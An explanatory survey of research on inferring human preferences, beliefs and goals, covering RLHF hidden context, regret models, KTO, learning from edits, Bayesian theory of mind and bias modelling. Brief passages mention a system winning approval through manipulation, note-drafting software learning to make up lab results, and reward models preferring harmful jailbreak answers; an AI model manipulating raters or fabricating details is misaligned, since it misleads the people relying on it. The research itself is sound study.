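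Freedman and colleagues also constructed an example of a plausible human bias. The simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, as the word "goal" suggests, but the robot assumed they had also considered and rejected a lava-free route that ended elsewhere. This seemingly small mistake led to a regret of 0.666.

They suggest erring towards a larger assumed set, which makes B3 less likely. This wouldn't correct the robot's mistake in the mud example. Even with the 10-metre path added to its set, the robot would still favour the conclusion that the person likes mud by about 2,200 to 1. The random choice sets also give little idea of how often each class would occur with real people.

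### When raters differ in ways the model cannot see

A reward model can go wrong even if the system knows exactly which options the rater had. Suppose 60% of raters value A at 5 and B at 0, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 10. Everyone reports their preference honestly. A wins 60% of comparisons, so with β at 1 the reward model puts A ahead by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4, and RLHF pushes the language model towards A. But B has the higher average value, at 0.4 × 10 = 4 compared with 0.6 × 5 = 3 for A.

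Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects the feedback but is missing from the reward model's input. In the example it is the rater's identity, but it can also be the rater's mood or instructions. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from well-off families. Most of these users would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training therefore teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less, which benefits the majority slightly but hurts the students who need the money a lot.

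With unlimited comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, the fitted reward model provably ranks outputs by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. This ranking matches the ranking by average value if hidden context acts as similar random noise on every option. Otherwise the two can differ, even when the majority prefers the option with the higher average in every pair. Raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences under Borda count. For example, someone who likes A best and B second can help A by ranking B last.

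No algorithm can recover the averages from comparisons alone. If the minority in the example valued B at 6 instead of 10, its average would be 2.4 and A would be the better choice, but every rater would give the same answers as before. Fitting numerical ratings by least squares does recover the average, but this assumes that one rater's 10 means twice as much as another's 5, and people's choices don't reveal such a common scale. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that it could be dangerous to cater to whoever has the most extreme preferences.

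Their own proposal, distributional preference learning, gives each output a range of possible values instead of a single score. In one version, the range is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and

P(A preferred to B) = Φ( (μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version spreads probability over a fixed list of values. A wide distribution signals that raters probably disagree for reasons the model can't see. A summary statistic, r², estimates how much of the variation in value the visible features explain.

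They tried this on a public dataset from Anthropic in which some raters had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The r² of the normal version was 0.89 on the helpfulness data and 0.77 on the harmlessness data, but 0.53 on the two combined. The method had detected the conflict without any data on which instructions each rater had followed.

They then tested the reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful answer above the safe one in 25.1% of cases, and the version with a fixed list of values initially did so in 32.1%. When they scored each answer by the low end of its distribution, the rate fell to 13.4%, while accuracy at judging helpfulness stayed at 66.2%.

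So the method is useful for finding disputed outputs and treating them with caution, but it doesn't measure how strongly people feel. It also treats the values of A and B as independent draws, although in each comparison both come from the same rater. In the example above, if the values were drawn independently from the true distributions, A would win only 48% of the time, with ties split evenly. That is a poor fit to the observed 60%, so the method would infer different distributions.

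### Other models of the rater

When raters compare clips of behaviour, such as a few seconds of driving, researchers usually assume that the raters add up the reward within each clip. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) argue that people also care about where a clip starts and ends. In one of their examples, the first clip shows a car speeding towards a wall but ends before the crash, and the second shows a car that was about to crash escaping with a scrape. The scrape is the only harm within either clip, so on the usual assumption raters should prefer the first.

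Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far the decisions in it fall short of the best ones available. If actions have certain outcomes,

regret = V\*(start) − [ reward in the clip + V\*(end) ]

where V\* is the value of a state to someone who acts optimally from then on. Say the scrape costs 1, the crash costs 100 and everything else is worth 0. The first clip has a regret of 0 − (0 − 100) = 100. The second has a regret of −1 − (−1 + 0) = 0, because a scrape was the best that the driver could still achieve. Preference probabilities then follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with negative regret in place of reward.

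Unlimited preferences of this kind provably identify a reward function with the right optimal policies, while preferences based on summed reward can fail to. For example, suppose a robot gets a reward of -1 per step until it reaches its goal. Adding 2 to every step's reward changes no comparison between clips of equal length, but the best policy becomes never reaching the goal.

Knox and colleagues tested which model describes people better by teaching participants a delivery game with known payoffs and then asking them to choose between pairs of clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants. The average prediction loss was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing, which means the choices participants actually made were typically given probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50%. The regret model also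 needed fewer preferences to produce near-optimal behaviour, though both models did so with enough data. The regret model predicted choices modestly better, but most of what determined each choice remained unexplained.

If people judge by regret but a system assumes they judge by summed reward, the system will learn how good each action is relative to the best one and treat that as the reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) studies this error. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) addresses the mismatch by influencing raters to judge the way the preference model assumes. It also cites work showing that the main method for fine-tuning language models follows from either assumption, regret or summed reward.

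Ethayarajh and colleagues take their human model from prospect theory, the account of risky choice by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. According to the theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and the median person in their experiments weighed a loss 2.25 times as heavily as an equal gain. KTO, short for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, borrows this structure to learn from single outputs that someone has marked as good or bad, like a thumbs up or down. No output needs a rival for the same prompt. For each output, training tries to increase

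- w₊ × sigmoid(b(r − z)) after a thumbs up
- w₋ × sigmoid(b(z − r)) after a thumbs down

Here r is the logarithm of the ratio of the output's probability under the new model to its probability under the reference model. The reference point z is an estimate of the KL divergence between the two models, and b sets how quickly the value levels off. Because the sigmoid is flat at both ends, examples far from the reference point have little influence. This protects the model from mislabelled examples, but it can also keep the model from learning from difficult examples that matter.

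KTO matched or beat DPO on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters. In one test, a model scored 53.5% on school mathematics problems after KTO and 40.0% after DPO. KTO still did better, at 50.0%, when it used only one output from each pair. On another model, KTO still outperformed DPO when Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded up to 90% of the positive examples.

This is good evidence that KTO works as a training method, but weak evidence that raters are loss-averse. The weights w₊ and w₋ are equal by default, and after adjusting for the number of examples of each kind, the recommended settings give gains as much weight as losses or slightly more. KTO also doesn't solve the problem of hidden context. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that when raters contradict one another, KTO with equal weights favours the majority's choice, which in the 60/40 example is A. A thumbs up records only approval, which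 a system might also win by manipulation.

### Learning from edits and interventions

People also reveal preferences unintentionally when they edit an assistant's work, for example by rewriting the opening of an email it drafted. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, show that one edit can serve as three kinds of training signal. A developer can train the model to imitate the edited text, train it to prefer the edited text to the draft, or use the amount of editing as a penalty to minimise. Imitation works poorly if users fix only part of what is wrong, because the model then learns to write half-fixed drafts. Learning from the comparison requires only that the edit improved the draft.

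In their theory, Misra and colleagues assume that the probability of a user changing draft y into y′, divided by the probability of changing y′ into y, equals the ratio of the two texts' probabilities under the best policy. The Bradley-Terry formula follows from this assumption. In tests with simulated users, they trained a separate policy on each signal, added one that combined two of them, and let an algorithm choose among the policies according to how much editing each one caused. This did better than relying on any single signal.

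Real edits don't always fit such a model, because the user may know things that the assistant doesn't. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) analysed 30,000 US medical encounters in which software drafted a note from the conversation and a clinician revised it. They estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one addition that the software's input didn't support. The clinician may have seen a lab result or spoken to a colleague. Software trained to reproduce such additions would learn to make up details such as lab results.

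Real edits of this kind aren't public, so Jeong and colleagues built a partly artificial dataset from 5,821 hospital admissions. Three small language models drafted discharge summaries, and a stronger model edited the drafts to match what clinicians had actually written. Nurse practitioners judged all 25 edits in a sample to be reasonable. Training on the raw edits brought summaries closer to the clinicians' versions but also added unsupported content. Filtering out unsupported edits and those that reflected personal style before training kept much of the improvement and largely avoided the unsupported content. The filter is itself a model of the clinician, because it has to infer the intention behind each change.

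Edits that reflect personal style are a problem for a shared model but useful for a personal assistant. *UPSHIFT* (Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues, 2026) extracts style preferences from requests such as "make it shorter" or "show the derivation". For each past conversation, the method records the language model's internal activations during its first reply and during a reply after feedback, then subtracts the first set from the second. It averages these differences over all of a user's conversations, which is meant to cancel out one-off corrections and leave lasting preferences. When the model answers a new question, the method adds a multiple of this average to its activations.

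Wang and colleagues tested this with 40 simulated users, each a language model playing a person based on a public LinkedIn profile. Each user had 60 conversations with the assistant, and another model with access to the profile then judged replies on ten new topics. For the smaller of two assistants, the best setting raised the Elo rating, a score computed from wins and losses, from 1364 to 1605, a gap that means winning about 80% of direct comparisons. For the larger assistant, the rating rose from 1342 to 1592.

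A further test on five of the users compared each user's own direction with other users' directions. The user's own direction beat the others by only 32 to 72 points on the smaller assistant and 37 to 105 on the larger. Much of the overall gain may therefore come from changes that almost any user would ask for. The profiles also contained no information about how the person likes their answers, so a language model guessed the "preferences" from the person's career. Because the method averages over the whole history, it cannot represent a user who wants brevity at work and detail at home, or whose taste has changed.

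Interventions are harder to interpret than edits. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) examines why people take over from an AI agent that is using a website for them. Sometimes the agent has ignored a requirement, such as a $100 limit for shoes. But people also step in because the agent is stuck in a loop or can't operate a menu, or to prevent a mistake they couldn't undo. Only an intervention over an ignored requirement gives much evidence of what the user wants. Users also fall into distinct groups, from hands-on to hands-off, so the absence of an intervention is less informative for some users than for others.

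*Q-OIL* (2026) reports a similar problem in robotics. It recorded when people took over from robots that were still learning, and compared the takeovers with a policy trained separately for each task. People tended to intervene when the robot seemed to be making slow progress, and their corrections were not optimal. A system would therefore be wrong to treat every takeover as a rejection of the robot's plan, or every correction as nearly the best action. *Q-OIL* also warns that methods tuned on simulated people may not work as well with real ones. The same caution applies to the results of Misra and Wang and their colleagues, because all their users were simulated.

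## Inferring beliefs and goals together

Most of the formulas so far assume that the person knows the relevant facts. The walker knows where each street leads and the rater has read both summaries, so the observer only has to infer the reward function. But people often act on false or incomplete beliefs, like the walker who set out for a closed café. An observer who overlooks this will mistake the effects of a belief for a preference.

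Inverse planning infers a person's goal from their actions. Bayesian theory of mind extends this by inferring the person's beliefs together with the goal.

### From actions back to beliefs and goals

The observer first needs a model that runs forwards, from mental states to behaviour:

1. The person starts with a goal g and a belief b₀, which gives a probability to each way the world might be. The observer has a prior over both.
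2. The person sees whatever is in view and updates the belief.
3. The person judges how good each action looks, given the goal and the current belief, and chooses by the Boltzmann formula.
4. The action changes the situation, and the person returns to step 2.

A planning problem in which the planner sees only part of the state is a partially observable Markov decision process. Bayes' rule inverts the model. If the observer can see the situation sₜ at every step from 1 to T, then

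P(g, b₀, …, b_T | actions, situations) ∝ P(g) P(b₀) × Π P(bₜ | bₜ₋₁, sₜ) P(aₜ | bₜ, g)

where Π means multiplying over all the steps. To get the probability of a goal on its own, the observer adds up the probabilities of all the belief histories that could go with it. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind*, use a version that also sums over situations the observer can't see.

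Suppose the walker wants either a drink or just a walk, and initially believes either that the café is open or that it is closed. All four combinations of goal and belief are equally likely. The café is closed, which anyone can see from the corner. At each choice, the option that suits the walker's goal and current belief is worth 2 units more than the other, and β is 1, so the walker chooses that option 88% of the time. The walker sets out, reaches the corner and turns back.

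| Goal | Belief at the start | Chance of setting out | Chance of turning back at the corner | Probability after setting out | Probability after turning back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drink | Open | 88% | 88% | 32% | 71% |
| Drink | Closed | 12% | 88% | 4% | 10% |
| Walk | Open | 88% | 12% | 32% | 10% |
| Walk | Closed | 88% | 12% | 32% | 10% |

When the walker sets out, the observer gives a 64% probability to the goal being the walk, because that goal explains setting out whatever the walker believed. Once the walker turns back, the probability that the goal was the drink rises to 81%, most of it for the case where the walker also held the false belief. If the observer then learned that the walker had known about the closure all along, the probability of the drink would fall to 50%. New evidence about the belief therefore changes the conclusion about the goal, even though the walker has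 done nothing more.

### Mazes and food trucks

In their 2009 experiments, Baker and colleagues tested the simpler case in which the person can see everything, so only the goal is unknown. Sixteen participants watched animated "aliens" move across a small grid towards one of three marked goals. A wall stood in the way, sometimes with a gap. Each of the 99 animations paused partway, and participants rated how likely each goal was.

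Participants' ratings depended on which paths were available to the alien as well as the path it took. If the wall had a gap and the alien went around the wall anyway, participants thought it less likely to be heading for the goal that the gap led to. When there was no gap, the same path did not make that goal seem less likely.

Baker and colleagues compared several versions of inverse planning with a rule of thumb that looks only at the latest move. The version that lets an alien change its goal along the way had a correlation of 0.97 with the ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement. The version with a single fixed goal had a correlation of 0.82. When another 16 participants saw longer paths and judged what the alien's goal had been at an earlier point, the correlations were 0.95 with changing goals and 0.57 with a fixed goal. The fixed-goal version could explain a change of direction only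 as noise, whereas people readily infer that someone has changed their mind. In the first experiment, that version fitted best when the researchers set the noise high.

The rule of thumb reached 0.96 in the first experiment, so most animations could not show whether participants were reasoning about plans. Its errors came from a small group of animations in which the latest move was ambiguous but the whole path was clear.

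*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) examined how people infer beliefs as well as desires. In its scenario, a hungry student leaves an office on a campus with two parking spots, where a Korean, a Lebanese or a Mexican food truck may be parked. The student can see the Korean truck in the near spot but walks past it and around a building, finds the Lebanese truck in the far spot, and goes back to the Korean one. Participants concluded that the student liked Mexican food best and had expected to find the Mexican truck, even though it was not in the scene.

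The model gives the same result. It assigns a small penalty to each step, so the detour makes sense only if the far spot might hold something the student likes better than Korean food. The student then turns back, which rules out the Lebanese truck as that better option. In the first experiment, 16 participants rated the student's desires and initial beliefs in many such scenes. In the second, participants saw only the path of someone whose tastes they knew. From this they inferred where three hidden food carts stood, and so what the person must have seen. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and the average ratings.

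| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Positions of hidden carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Person always knows the true situation | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Rule of thumb based on movement | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

Taking false beliefs out of the model made it worse at predicting judgements about desires too, as the café example suggests. The rule of thumb did about as well as the full model on beliefs, but its weights had to be fitted separately for each experiment, and it did poorly on everything else.

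These correlations measure agreement with human observers. The researchers designed the paths, so there was no real student whose beliefs they could check. They also left out five of the 78 scenes in the first experiment because no rational student would have taken those paths. Real people sometimes act irrationally, and the results provide little evidence about how to interpret such behaviour. The model also assumes that desires stay the same during each scene, although beliefs can change.

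People use similar reasoning to decide whether someone is worth watching. In a treasure hunt designed by Ying and colleagues, more than 200 participants could explore a map themselves or, at a smaller cost, watch an expert take one step. The expert knew which of several wizards held a useful amulet. On one map, participants watched for 2.9 steps on average. With two more wizards on the map, they watched for 7.0, because the expert's path took longer to reveal which wizard had the amulet. A model that infers the expert's goal and weighs the value of watching against its cost predicted about the same numbers, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.83 with participants' behaviour across all maps.

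### False beliefs about how a device works

The student was wrong about where a truck was parked. People can also be wrong about what their actions do, like a driver who brakes too late because they underestimate how far a car slides on ice.

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, infer such mistakes from behaviour. They assume that the person acts nearly optimally for the dynamics they believe in, with the maximum-causal-entropy form of noise. The method goes as follows:

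1. Set the person several tasks with known goals and record what they do.
2. Search for the dynamics under which the recorded actions would be most probable.
3. On a new task, use those dynamics to work out what the person expects each action to achieve.
4. Infer their goal from those expectations, or help by choosing the action that really has the expected effect.

Because the goals in step 1 are known, the system can learn the person's beliefs and then use them to infer unknown goals. Learning the beliefs takes several tasks with different targets. If the person is always trying to reach the same spot, any behaviour can be explained by a belief that every button leads straight there. Reddy and colleagues also tried limiting the person's imagined outcomes to those that some real action could produce, which helped when the beliefs were close to the truth.

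In a simulated grid, ordinary inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) could not recover the rewards of people who misunderstood the controls. It learned accurate rewards when the researchers first estimated these people's false beliefs about the controls and included them in the human model. A method that estimated rewards and beliefs at the same time did better than chance but much worse than estimating the beliefs first.

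Reddy and colleagues then asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players crashed often, as if they underestimated gravity, and the dynamics of a slower game best explained their actions. When an assistant translated their actions into ones that would have the effect they seemed to expect, they landed successfully more often and crashed less. Their agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

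The inferred dynamics were useful in the study, but the players may not have believed the game worked that way. Someone who knows how fast the game runs may still be unable to plan at that speed, and may fall back on a simpler picture of it. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge this alternative. The assistant can help in either case, but a tutor would need to know which explanation is right to decide whether to explain the physics or slow down the game. The method also assumes that the person's beliefs don't change with practice. In the game and the other continuous task, it described those beliefs with at most seven numbers.

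### People who plan a few steps at a time

A Boltzmann-rational person knows the value of every action but occasionally chooses a worse one. Knowing those values would require solving the whole problem in advance, which real people rarely do. They more often plan part of the way, act, and then plan again.

In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the modelled person searches for a plan until a randomly drawn search budget runs out, then heads for the most promising point found so far. The search is noisy. It explores a possible next state with probability proportional to exp(−f/γ), where f is the cost of reaching that state plus a rough estimate of the remaining distance to the goal, and γ here sets the amount of noise. The person plans again when the partial plan ends or something unexpected happens.

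The algorithm keeps a collection of hypotheses, each with a goal and a partial plan. With each new observation, it extends only the plans that have run out and gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted what happened, so it doesn't need to solve the task for every possible goal before it starts.

One test is a maze with locked doors, where each key works only once. A player who wants a blue gem uses their only key on the nearest door, gets closer to the gem, and is then stuck at a second door. An observer who assumes the player plans well would look for a different goal to explain this path. The new algorithm inferred that the player wanted the blue gem and had not planned far enough ahead.

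In a pilot study, eight people judged the goals behind ten such paths, six of which contained mistakes or ended in failure. The new algorithm's inferences had a correlation of 0.89 with their judgements, compared with 0.51 for Bayesian IRL with Boltzmann noise. On a path where the player turned back to fetch a forgotten key, Bayesian IRL still favoured the wrong gem, because Boltzmann noise implies that people fairly often undo their own steps for no reason.

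The gain in accuracy was less clear. Three-quarters of the way through each path in the maze, the algorithm's top guess was right 74% of the time. A version of Bayesian IRL that had seen the whole path in advance was right 80% of the time, but it took eight times as long per step. Without that advantage, Bayesian IRL did no better than guessing. On paths produced by five real people, the new algorithm was right 79% of the time in one domain and 73% in another, so it does not depend on people planning exactly as it assumes.

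### Following ambiguous instructions

Instructions can also be evidence about a plan. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) presents CLIPS, a method that models how a speaker with a given goal would act and talk. CLIPS combines the evidence from actions and instructions into a distribution over goals, then chooses the help with the lowest expected cost.

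Suppose someone asks an assistant for "the key" when there is a red one and a blue one, and their movements make it 70% likely that they need the red one. If the penalty is 10 for bringing the wrong key and 2 for bringing both, then bringing only the red key has an expected penalty of 0.3 × 10 = 3, so the assistant should bring both. An assistant that acted only on the most likely goal would bring the red key and be wrong 30% of the time.

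In experiments, CLIPS inferred goals more accurately than the comparison methods and chose actions that led to more efficient plans. It does not yet handle large numbers of goals, and it does not plan ahead to gather missing information, for example by asking which key the person meant.

### Language models inside the inference

All of these methods need someone to write down the possible goals first. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, whose tests had between 3 and 20 possible goals, call this an important limitation because people can pursue endlessly many. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) instead generates candidate goals from the scene. In a game where a player stacks lettered blocks to spell a word, the method suggests "pink" when "i" is on top of "n", then uses Bayesian inference to keep or drop the word as more blocks move.

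Language models can suggest preferences that might explain a person's behaviour in ordinary situations. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) have a language model list possible preferences, consider the situation from the person's position, and estimate how likely each action would be under each preference. A separate calculation applies Bayes' rule to these estimates.

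They tested this with a variant of the food-truck problem. Someone passes an open Chinese restaurant, walks on until they can see that a Japanese restaurant is closed, then returns and eats at the Chinese one. The best explanation is that they prefer Japanese food, then Chinese, then Mexican, which was also available. Given 20 possible explanations, the method assigned this one a probability of 48.4%. GPT-4o, the OpenAI model it used, assigned it only 1.2% when asked directly, less than the 5% it would get if all 20 were equally likely. A single prompt to reason through all the steps raised this to 11.9%. Two other prompting methods raised the probability that the person preferred Chinese food, which is what the final action suggests if you ignore what the person had believed.

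When the Japanese restaurant was open and the person turned away, the full method gave the same explanation a probability of only 0.3%. The method therefore took into account what the person could have known, rather than just favouring whichever restaurant they walked towards.

Language models can also estimate the chance of each action when the possible answers are given. Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* using MMToM-QA, a benchmark with 600 questions about 134 videos of a simulated person looking for things in a home. People answered 93.0% of the questions correctly. Accuracy was 65.2% when a language model with 8 billion parameters estimated the chances without special training, and only 69.4% with a model about 50 times larger.

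Training helped more than size. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model on similar household scenes and used it to adjust the large one:

adjusted probability ∝ large model × (trained small model / untrained small model)

If training doubled the small model's probability for an action, the large model's probability for that action also doubles, before rescaling. The best version scored 81.3%.

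A more recent method does better by keeping track of who knows what. Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?*, give the example of Jessica, who tells Kevin to look for a magazine in a cabinet when it is actually on the table. She was probably trying to help if she thought it was in the cabinet, but misleading him if she knew where it was. Their method records what each character saw, heard and did, then picks out the records relevant to the question. With GPT-4o, it scored 95.0% on MMToM-QA, slightly above the human score, and 92.6% on a benchmark about social interactions.

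In one test, an object moves while a character isn't looking. The system correctly identified where the character thought the object was in 99% of cases with the record of each character's perspective, but in only 22% without it. Both versions always had the object's true location, so the failures came from attributing that information to the character.

*Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) gives the language model a larger role. The language model reads a description and a series of pictures, then writes a formal model of both the environment and the person, and a Bayesian program does the inference. Some of the maze puzzles use the same pictures with different written rules. For example, a key may open every door of its colour, or only a door of another colour. This tests whether the system uses the text, because the same path can support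 different inferences under different rules.

With Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fairly small Google model, the method matched human judgements more closely than larger models that answered directly, including OpenAI's o3. When Gemini wrote the same formal models but did the inference itself, the match was significantly worse. Gelpí and colleagues' results also suggest that the explicit calculation helps, though GPT-4o and o3 date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may need it less.

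### Habits written as programs

Much everyday behaviour follows a routine, and predicting it may not require knowing what the person wants. You can expect a pedestrian to wait for the green light without knowing where they are going. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a language model to write short Python programs that might have produced the observed behaviour, such as one that picks up each toy and puts it on a chair.

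The system weights the programs by Bayes' rule. Each program predicts one action at each step. That action gets probability 1 − ε, and the other actions share the remaining ε equally. With five possible actions and ε at 0.1, a correct prediction multiplies a program's weight by 0.9 and a wrong one by 0.025. If two programs start with equal weight, and after eight steps one has been right every time and the other wrong twice, the first outweighs the second by (0.9/0.025)², or about 1,300 to 1. The system then runs the most probable programs and combines their predictions.

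The method was up to 50% more accurate than competing ones, which included copying behaviour directly and a form of inverse planning with language models. In a simple grid world, it predicted the actions of human players as accurately as other people did. It also needs little computation once the programs exist, whereas inverse planning has to keep evaluating possible goals. But some of the tests suited it especially well, because ten hand-written programs had generated much of the behaviour it had to predict in the grid world.

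A program of this kind is more like a copy of the person than an account of what they want. If someone always walks to the café at four because they wrongly think it is open, the program can accurately predict tomorrow's walk, but an assistant relying on it would have no reason to tell them that the café is closed.

### Answering directly, and what the tests leave out

Chatbots usually answer questions about people without a separate inference program. Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-4 correctly answered 94% of one type of belief question on the MMToM-QA benchmark but did worse at inferring goals. Gelpí and colleagues cite earlier studies in which small changes to a story sharply lowered models' high scores, which suggests that the models had learned shortcuts.

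None of these tests examines what a chatbot infers about its own user, though the UPSHIFT experiment in the previous section provides some indirect evidence. Each simulated user's own direction worked better than other users' directions, so the model's internal activity must have contained some information specific to that user. But the experiment doesn't show which beliefs or traits the model had inferred.

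The test material is also much simpler than daily life. It consists mainly of grids, simulated homes and short stories, which state or show everything that matters and last a few dozen steps at most. Real evidence about a person is spread over months and mixed with many irrelevant details. The amount of computation needed also becomes a problem in daily life. Even in a simulated computer network with 20 possible goals, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' algorithm took an average of 28 seconds per step. According to Jha and colleagues, methods that combine inverse planning with language models often generate thousands of tokens (word fragments) for a single prediction.

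Most of these tests also supply a list of possible answers that always includes the right one. An assistant that makes its own list can leave out the right explanation, and Bayes' rule will then divide all the probability among the wrong ones. If the walker in the café example had gone to the corner to meet a friend who didn't turn up, the observer would still be 81% sure that the walker had wanted a drink.

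## Modelling human error, and why behaviour alone cannot reveal it

Someone on a diet eats cake at a party and regrets it the next morning. They had no false belief about the cake, so ignorance doesn't explain the choice. It wasn't a random slip either, because the same thing happens at most parties. Boltzmann rationality assumes that people are more likely to choose the options they prefer, so an observer who relies on it has to conclude that the dieter prefers eating cake to keeping to the diet. The observer needs a model of the dieter's error to reach any other conclusion.

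*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A model could predict this person's behaviour well and still be wrong about what they value.

### Temptation as part of the human model

Evans and colleagues built a human model that allows for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, a common account of temptation. In the models described so far, a reward d steps away counts for γᵈ of its full value. Under hyperbolic discounting, it counts for 1/(1 + kd), where a higher k means a more impatient person. This curve falls steeply at first and then flattens, so a person's preference between two rewards can reverse as the rewards get closer. If k is 1 and d is in days, $110 tomorrow counts as $55, and the person would rather have $100 now. But $110 in 31 days counts as $3.44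 and $100 in 30 days as $3.23, so from a month away the person plans to wait for the larger sum. This reversal can't happen with a constant discount factor.

Suppose that eating the cake is worth 6 units to the dieter, and that regret costs 9 units one step later. The cake then costs 3 units overall. With k at 1, its value to the dieter is

- 6/4 − 9/5 = −0.3 three steps before the cake arrives
- 6 − 9/2 = 1.5 once it is on the plate

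The dieter therefore goes to the party intending to refuse the cake but then usually eats it (82% of the time if β is 1). An observer who knows β but leaves out the discounting will infer that the cake is worth 1.5 units more than no cake, when it is actually worth 3 units less.

People with this bias may or may not foresee it. Evans and colleagues model both types in a grid with several places to eat. The "naive" person takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and gives in. The "sophisticated" person predicts the lapse and takes a longer route that avoids the shop. Given a person's route, the researchers compute the probability of every combination of preferences, beliefs, impatience, randomness and whether the person is naive or sophisticated. The two main explanations for the naive person's route are that they act very randomly, or that they are naive and like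 the café somewhat more than doughnuts. If they liked it much more, they would have resisted. If a noodle shop on the longer route is closed, a person who goes that way may instead have wanted noodles and not known it was closed.

In another test, the person ate doughnuts on two visits and took the longer route to the café on another. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that they preferred the café, while a model without temptation favoured doughnuts. Of 50 human judges, 54% chose the café, with a margin of error of 7 points, which is weak evidence that people reason the same way. The evidence was clearer when 120 people had already seen the person choose the café twice. They rated temptation as the best explanation for stopping at the doughnut shop, and avoiding temptation as the best explanation for the detour. Without that history, people more often suggested false beliefs or ordinary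 preferences.

The model also treats the undiscounted values as what the person really wants, so the lapse counts as a mistake and the resolution to eat well does not. Most people would probably agree, but the walks provide no evidence for this assumption.

### Biases as changes to the planning equation

Hyperbolic discounting is one of many known biases. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, describe a range of them as changes to the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state for someone who plans optimally:

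V(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) ]

The sum is over the possible next states s′. In this equation, the value of a state is the reward from the best available action plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the possible outcomes.

| Part of the equation | Change | Resulting bias |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum over actions | Replace it with an average that favours better actions | Boltzmann noise |
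| Probabilities P | Exaggerate the likeliest outcomes | Illusion of control |
| Probabilities P | Shift weight towards good or bad outcomes | Optimism or pessimism |
| Reward r | Compress large amounts and weight losses differently from gains | Loss aversion |
| Sum of present and future reward | Count the best moment instead of the total | Neglect of duration |
| Discount factor γ | Lower it, or ignore everything beyond h steps | Myopia |

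Chan and colleagues simulated people with each bias and had an observer infer the reward using either the correct human model or the Boltzmann model. They used simulations because researchers can't give a volunteer one particular bias, and have no independent record of a real person's reward function to check the answer against. They scored the observer by log loss, which is −ln of the probability it gave to the true reward, so lower is better.

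They also found, more surprisingly, that a biased person can reveal more than an optimal one if the observer knows the bias. In 20 small random environments, this held for at least one strength of every bias tested except loss aversion. Boltzmann noise has this effect because the frequency of a mistake shows how bad it is.

Myopia helps for a different reason. One of their environments is an icy 5-by-5 grid with holes and two reward squares, each worth between 0 and 4. An optimal person detours around a hole to reach a reward worth 4 whether the other reward is worth 1 or nothing, so the observer can't tell these two cases apart. A person who looks only five steps ahead goes for the smaller reward if it is worth 1 but not if it is worth nothing, so the observer can tell from their route which case it is.

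The same thing happened in a driving simulator, where the driver had to merge and the observer considered four possible reward functions. Guessing evenly among them gives a log loss of 1.39. The observer learned almost nothing from drivers who planned seven steps ahead, with a loss of 1.38, because they merged in much the same way whatever their preferences. For drivers who planned three steps ahead, the loss was 0.69, because those who cared a lot about speed left the road to overtake and the others merged.

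Chan and colleagues also found that ignoring the bias can make inference much worse. Suppose the larger reward is at the top of the grid and the smaller one at the bottom, and the person looks at most four steps ahead. They see only the reward at the bottom and walk to it. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality thinks the person knew about both rewards, and concludes that the one at the bottom can't be much smaller than the one at the top. In the random environments and the driving simulator, errors of this kind hurt inference far more than the biases themselves did.

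Sometimes the observer would have done better to ignore the behaviour. The grid has 25 possible combinations of rewards, so an observer who keeps a uniform prior has a log loss of 3.2, while one who becomes confident in the wrong answer and gives the true one a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a loss of 6.9. The Boltzmann observer in these comparisons used a fixed β of 10, which assumes that the person makes few mistakes. An observer who fitted β to the data might have been less confident and so had a lower loss.

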